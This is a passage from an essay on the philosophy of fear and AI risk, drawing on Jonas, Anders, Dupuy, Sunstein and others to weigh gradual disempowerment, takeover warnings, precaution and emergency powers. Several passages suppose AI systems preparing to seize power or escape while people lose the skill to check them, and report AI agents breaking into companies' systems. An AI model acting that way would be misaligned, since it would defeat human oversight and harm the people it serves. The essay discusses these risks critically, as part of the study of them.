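Some of these philosophers also relied on claims about what machines could not do. Eisikovits wrote in 2023 that AI was far from being able to plan the intermediate goals a takeover would require. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and some broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Floridi called concern about superintelligence "laughable" on the grounds that nobody had any idea how to begin building a machine that thinks. Since then, AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.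 His confidence no longer looks justified, whether or not such systems think.

Dennett's description of machines as "clueless" is also less accurate now, but only part of his argument depends on it. As machines become more competent, people who trust them make fewer mistakes but have less reason to practise working without them, so they are more likely to lose their skills. Dennett's warning about giving machines authority too early still applies when companies leave capable agents unsupervised.

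Eisikovits's argument about judgement and Coeckelbergh's about belief do not depend on machines being stupid, and gradual disempowerment requires them to be very capable. Vallor's argument depends partly on the claim that machines have no inner life, which no performance test can settle. She told Nautilus that Hinton was "so far out over his skis" when he talked about machines' knowledge and experience. Her image of a mirror pointing backwards is easier to challenge, since AI has solved mathematical problems that no human had. But she had in mind crises facing civilisation, and mathematics is a much narrower test.

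### Can both dangers be real?

A gradual handover can also make a takeover easier, as it does in AI 2027. People who have lost the skill to check a machine's work would be less likely to notice it preparing to seize power, and less able to cope without it if they had to switch it off. Dennett and Eisikovits therefore had good reason to worry about delegation, but that doesn't mean people who fear a takeover are worrying about the wrong thing.

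*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws on three forms of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. Domination means that AI systems actively exercise power over people. Incapacitation means that they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and disenfranchisement means that they play the main role in determining humanity's future. Domination is closest to what people usually mean by a takeover, but all three could happen in the same world. The paper also suggests that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI.

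Kulveit and colleagues warn that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. The manager's software already does what she asks, so making it follow her instructions more closely would not help her. She could protect her judgement by assessing a random sample of applications each month before looking at their scores, and by interviewing a few people the software had rejected. This would take her company a few hours, but it would not protect against a superintelligence that tried to seize power.

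## Can fear be a guide to action?

A manager who gives up a few hours a month to protect her judgement must be at least a little afraid of losing it, and her fear does some good. The German philosophers Hans Jonas and Günther Anders both thought people were not nearly afraid enough of what they had built. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later developed ideas from both. All three wrote mainly about nuclear weapons and the environment, but much of what they argued also applies to AI, as do the objections.

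### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that earlier moral philosophers could focus on how people treat those around them, because nobody then had the power to ruin the distant future. Now that people have this power, he argued, they must act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, explains that Jonas thought an argument could prove that people have a duty, but would not move them to act unless they also felt its force. Fear makes them feel it when a danger is close. But few people feel much for strangers who may be alive in 200 years, so for distant dangers, Jonas wanted people to produce the fear themselves by imagining the harm until it disturbed them.

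Jonas called this the heuristic of fear. "Heuristic" comes from the Greek word for discovery, and he thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss. He also thought they recognise evil more easily than good. Many people who could not define a good human life, for instance, can tell that something is missing from an economy that mostly runs calculations no human wants. Jonas considered fear an "extremely useful first word" in moral thinking, though not the last.

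Jonas also held that when a hopeful forecast and a gloomy one are both credible, people should act on the gloomy one. He argued that natural change happens in small steps and its mistakes are survivable, whereas a vast technological project can go wrong everywhere at once. People may also be unable to stop such a project once it gathers momentum. Most importantly, humanity can do without paradise but cannot recover from extinction. Jonas accepted that people must sometimes gamble with the lives of others, and that a leader might even risk everything to escape a supreme evil. But most new technology is meant to improve life, and he thought nobody may risk "the existence or essence of man as a whole" for an improvement (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

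The word "essence" makes Jonas's rule broader than a ban on risking extinction. It would also forbid Kurzweil's merger with machines if the resulting beings were no longer human in the sense that matters. Jonas also feared slow disasters more than sudden ones. He thought pollution and exhausted resources would be harder to prevent than nuclear war, because everyone contributes to them by living in a modern society. People who worry about a gradual loss of agency could make the same argument about AI.

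But the rule is easy to abuse. Jonas wanted people to be willing to fear even "merely conjectural" forecasts, so he has less protection than Price against someone who invents a terrible enough disaster.

### Anders on what people cannot imagine

Anders, a German Jew who spent the Nazi years in exile, believed that history entered its last phase on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Humanity could now destroy itself, and even complete disarmament would not remove the knowledge of how to do it.

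Anders thought people could not take in the danger of the bomb because of a growing gap between what they can make and what they can imagine. He named this gap after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. A person can mourn one death, but nobody can picture the deaths of millions, and Anders wrote that whatever is "too great" leaves people unmoved. He called the result blindness to apocalypse. In a text quoted by Aphelis, he insisted that those in charge of the bomb were as incompetent as everyone else, because their imaginations had the same limits.

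Dupuy supports this with an example from history in Church Life Journal's *Nuclear Peace as the Mock Version of the Gospel*. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, American leaders had six ways to make Japan surrender without an invasion. They considered five of them, if only briefly, and rejected them. They never discussed the sixth, dropping the bomb, because they took it for granted. On this account, nobody really decided to use the bomb, whereas the frightened governments in Vinge's forecast would know what they were doing.

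In his main book, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, Anders also described a "Promethean shame" that people feel before their own machines (Against the Current, 2026). Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* explains it as a wish to be like a manufactured object, which an engineer can repair, replace or upgrade. Someone who feels this shame may not fear the machine at all, and may gladly let it make her decisions because she thinks she is inferior to it.

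In 1980 Anders applied the idea of the gap to computers. He observed that they could produce far more data in a second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours. Fuchs has since extended the idea to companies that profit from big data, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. The gap might also help explain why someone can read that AI may kill eight billion people and then ask a chatbot to draft an email, though it would be simpler to say that the person gives the risk low priority or feels helpless.

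If Anders is right that our feelings stop growing somewhere between one death and a million, people cannot judge the size of a danger by how frightened they are. They also need estimates, however rough.

### Jonah and Nineveh

People who frighten others into preventing a disaster will look wrong afterwards. The Bible's example is Jonah, whom God sends to the wicked city of Nineveh. *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh* quotes his entire message: "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" The inhabitants believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, and God sees that they have turned from evil and spares them. On the forty-first day the city is still standing, and Jonah is furious. *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah* offers a comic reading in which Jonah thinks God never wanted to carry out the threat and used him as cover for backing down.

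Jonah told Nineveh that it would be overthrown in forty days, and he did not add "unless you repent". His statement was false if taken as a prediction, but it may have saved the city by warning its people. The city's survival alone does not prove that it did.

| | People heed the warning | People ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and preventable | The city survives | The city falls |
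| There is no danger | The city survives | The city survives |

When people heed a warning, the outcome is the same whether or not the danger was real. Jonas therefore thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists because things turned out well. Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* quotes his defence of them: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

A warning may prevent the disaster it predicts, but every false prophet could claim that his did. To tell whether a warning worked, people need to know what would have caused the disaster and whether anything they did stopped it. If governments halted the development of superintelligence and nothing terrible happened, Coxon's critics could say he had been wrong, and his supporters could say he had saved the world. If testers caught a model preparing to escape and engineers fixed the fault, both sides would at least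 have a record to argue about.

*The Jonah Paradox* (Patheos, 2015) quotes a book in which Dupuy names this family of paradoxes after both Jonah and Jonas. He thinks warnings usually fail because people do not believe what they already know. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy gives the example of the philosopher Henri Bergson, who considered a European war both probable and impossible until Germany declared war on France in 1914. Bergson was then struck by how easily it had become real.

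Anders had illustrated the same problem in his own version of the story of Noah. Tired of being ignored when he warns people, Noah dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that many people have died. They ask who, and he says that they have. They ask when, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help him build an ark, so that what Noah said may become false.

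Most warnings do not need this kind of performance. The French traffic service Bison Futé tells drivers how crowded the roads will be if nobody changes plans, so an empty road does not prove it wrong. A prophet claims to know what will actually happen, so he has to allow for the audience's reaction. Dupuy looks for a fixed point, a prediction that still comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Suppose 9,000 cars would normally use a road, and one driver stays at home for every two cars in the forecast. A forecast of 9,000 would leave 4,500 cars on the road. A forecast of 6,000 would keep 3,000 drivers at home and leave 6,000 cars on the road, as predicted.

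A flat prediction about a preventable catastrophe makes itself false, because people prevent the catastrophe if they are told it will happen, and relax and let it happen if they are told it won't. Dupuy proposes announcing instead that people will avoid the catastrophe "barring an accident". He gives the accident a tiny weight, ε, which must never be zero, because people cannot be frightened into preventing a disaster that has no place in the future. He does not regard ε as an ordinary probability. In his account, the future is fixed but not fully determinate, and it contains both the catastrophe and its avoidance.

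Dupuy takes the Cold War as his model. Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, counted dozens of occasions when nuclear war nearly began, and concluded that "we lucked out". Dupuy thinks these near misses also protected people by keeping them from becoming complacent. The AI hacks of July 2026 may have had a similar effect. But people can also conclude from near misses that they will always escape, and with a superintelligence there might be no near miss to learn from.

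In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) rejects as absurd the claim that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain. He is nevertheless often said to recommend treating catastrophe as certain, and the publisher's summary of his *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023) comes close to this, stating that once a major catastrophe seems possible, people must assume it will occur. Dupuy distinguishes certainty, which concerns what people know, from necessity, which concerns the event. He wants people to imagine looking back on a catastrophe and seeing it as inevitable, though it was improbable beforehand.

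This difficult theory of time may be unnecessary. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional warning, like a traffic forecast, and readers can accept it and still expect to survive because they think nobody will build it. Dupuy would probably reply that people do not believe conditional warnings strongly enough to act. Researchers could test this psychological claim, which he supports with stories and historical examples.

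### Fitting fear and useful fear

A child who fears monsters under the bed is mistaken, because there are no monsters. A diver who panics when her air runs low is right about the danger, but panic makes it harder for her to reach the surface. Ferguson uses examples like these to distinguish whether fear is fitting, meaning that it matches its object, from whether it is useful. A person's fear, or lack of it, can also reveal character, as when a reckless driver is less afraid than he ought to be.

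People who argue about AI often confuse whether fear is justified with whether it is useful. A campaigner may find that frightening messages bring in more donations, but that is not evidence about the danger. Someone who tells a worried friend that losing sleep will not help may be right, but has not shown that there is nothing to worry about. A person who wrongly expects a robot army could still, by luck, support a sensible law on AI testing.

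Jonas thought fear for future generations was both fitting and useful, but he also said people had a duty to summon it. That duty seems impossible to fulfil, because nobody can just decide to be afraid. Ferguson replies that people can at least direct their imagination. A driver who once narrowly avoided a crash can call the scene to mind whenever he approaches the same junction. On this reading, Jonas asks people to picture the danger seriously and then consider whether fear fits it, and they may find, after an honest effort, that it doesn't.

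Anxiety may be more fitting than fear when the danger is uncertain. The American philosopher Charlie Kurth defends anxiety in *The Anxious Mind* (2018). People become anxious when they face what he calls problematic uncertainty, which can be about what to do as well as about whether there is a threat. He is especially interested in the unease people feel over a hard decision, which makes them pause, gather information and reconsider. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home may lie awake, but she may also visit more homes and ask better questions than she would if she felt nothing.

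Kurth's account suits the unpredictable future that Vinge described. An engineer who feels uneasy about a new model may run another test before releasing it. But anxious people also want relief, and may stop at the first answer that provides it or read only writers who agree with them. Most of the people surveyed at Soares's Harvard event, for example, shared his concern before he spoke. Ferguson cites research suggesting that frightening messages can make people think more critically, but also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral reasoning mostly justifies what people already feel.

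Anxiety is also most useful to those who can do something to reduce the uncertainty, such as a company that can test its model and delay the release. Most members of the public cannot do this, and reading another article is unlikely to settle a question on which experts disagree.

### When every choice is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein points out that precautions carry risks of their own. A ban on the pesticide DDT protects wildlife but may leave people exposed to malaria. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. If the principle forbids whatever might cause serious harm, it forbids both taking a precaution and not taking it. People find the principle useful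 as a guide only because they concentrate on one vivid danger and overlook the rest.

A pause in AI development could delay medical cures or let a less careful country take the lead. People who imagine only one danger, whether a rogue machine or losing to China, will overlook the others.

Jonas could reply that the dangers are unequal, since humanity would survive a delay in finding cures. Sunstein partly agrees, and accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is terrible enough and nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, while still weighing that option's disadvantages.

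Fear of the worst case can guide a choice only if the options have different worst cases. If people might need advanced AI to stop an engineered plague, they could be risking extinction whether they build it or not. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock", and that any path to a really great future must eventually pass through it. By his definition, never building it could be a catastrophe in itself. Jonas would disagree, since people who never reach a great future still exist and are still human, so he and Bostrom could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do.

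Dupuy thinks precaution is too weak. He says officials who follow it tend to ask for more research, when people already know enough about the danger but do not believe it. His criticism fits climate change better than AI, because experts disagree about how large the danger from AI is, and research could still change their minds.

### Fear and emergency powers

Jonas gave his critics good reason to worry about what frightened people might accept. He thought a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might cope better with the environmental crisis than liberal democracy, and he wrote in his memoirs that some limits on freedom would be essential for survival. The philosopher Karl Popper publicly accused him of favouring dictatorship. Ferguson cites a more generous reading, that Jonas described tyranny to persuade people to change before it became the only practical option. Ferguson also cites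 Richard Wolin, a historian of ideas, who would consider emergency measures only as a last resort and only with compelling evidence of an approaching catastrophe.

*New Humanist* applied this worry to AI in its Winter 2025 issue. It argues that experts who believe extinction is near could dismiss public consultation, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries, and that legislators who want to be seen to act could agree. It warns that laws passed in a panic remain after the panic fades. One of its examples is a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models, while warning that such a system could entrench authoritarian regimes. Hinton, Bengio and others have also called for expert agencies with the authority to act quickly, which would leave less time for public debate.

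The magazine still sees a role for governments. It wants them to make laws in public, limit their scope, let people challenge them and make them easy to reverse. By these standards it rates the European Union's AI Act fairly well, but regrets that the Act has no expiry date to force legislators to reconsider it. It also acknowledges the opposite danger, that companies will lobby until the law is too weak.

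In the United States, a weak government response has so far been the more visible problem. Three months after Coxon's post, Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI. This offers little reassurance to people who worry about emergency powers. Governments usually take such powers after an attack or a disaster, whereas September's alarm followed a resignation and some hacks that did limited damage.

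Expiry dates are a sensible safeguard for inspections and reporting rules, which legislators can renew if the danger still looks real. They suit a ban on superintelligence less well, because its supporters fear a mistake that nobody could correct, and letting the ban lapse once might be enough to allow it.

### Dread, fatalism and hope

Fear can also make people give up. Dupuy criticises the French "collapsologists", who predict the end of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that global society was certain to collapse within a few years of 2030, and that nobody could do more than slightly alter the course of the collapse. Dupuy thinks such writers discourage people from acting just as much as optimists do. But the fatalists' forecast becomes more likely to come true when people despair, unlike the optimists' forecast, which becomes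 less likely when people relax.

Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99 percent could keep people from acting if they take it to mean that nothing will help. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is frightening, but a good outcome could still be likely. It is unknown whether such fatalism is a common reason for inaction on AI.

Aristotle thought fear depended on hope. In the *Rhetoric* he observed that fear makes people deliberate, and that nobody deliberates about what is hopeless. Philosophers today often define hope as wanting something while believing it is possible but not certain. By that definition, people can both fear a catastrophe and hope to avoid it, but anyone certain of the outcome can do neither.

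Some thinkers offer hope as a better guide than fear. The German philosopher Ernst Bloch did so in *The Principle of Hope*. Jonas wrote his book partly in reply, because he distrusted people who would risk the present world for a perfect one. In arguments about AI, hope often means faith in the technology. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, Singler describes a spectrum from existential despair to existential hope, with people who want AI to advance much faster at the hopeful end. She says her own position shifts with the issue. But people can also hope that governments will agree to stop AI development, or that engineers will make a superintelligence safe.

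The American philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a kind of hope that might suit people who cannot picture the future. In *Radical Hope* (2006), he writes about Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people who led them onto a reservation after the buffalo had gone. The Crow had measured a good life by success in hunting and war, and neither was now possible. Plenty Coups trusted that something good would come, though he had no way yet to say what it would be. Parents who don't know what to prepare their children for are in a milder version of his position. His example helps less with the fear of extinction, because the Crow survived to find out what their new life could be.

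Hope may also affect whether people believe in a danger at all. Dupuy cites an English researcher who found that communities seem to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. If so, campaigners who describe the end of the world without saying what anyone could do about it are harder to believe. In Anders's story, the carpenter can act on Noah's warning the same evening because there is an ark to build.
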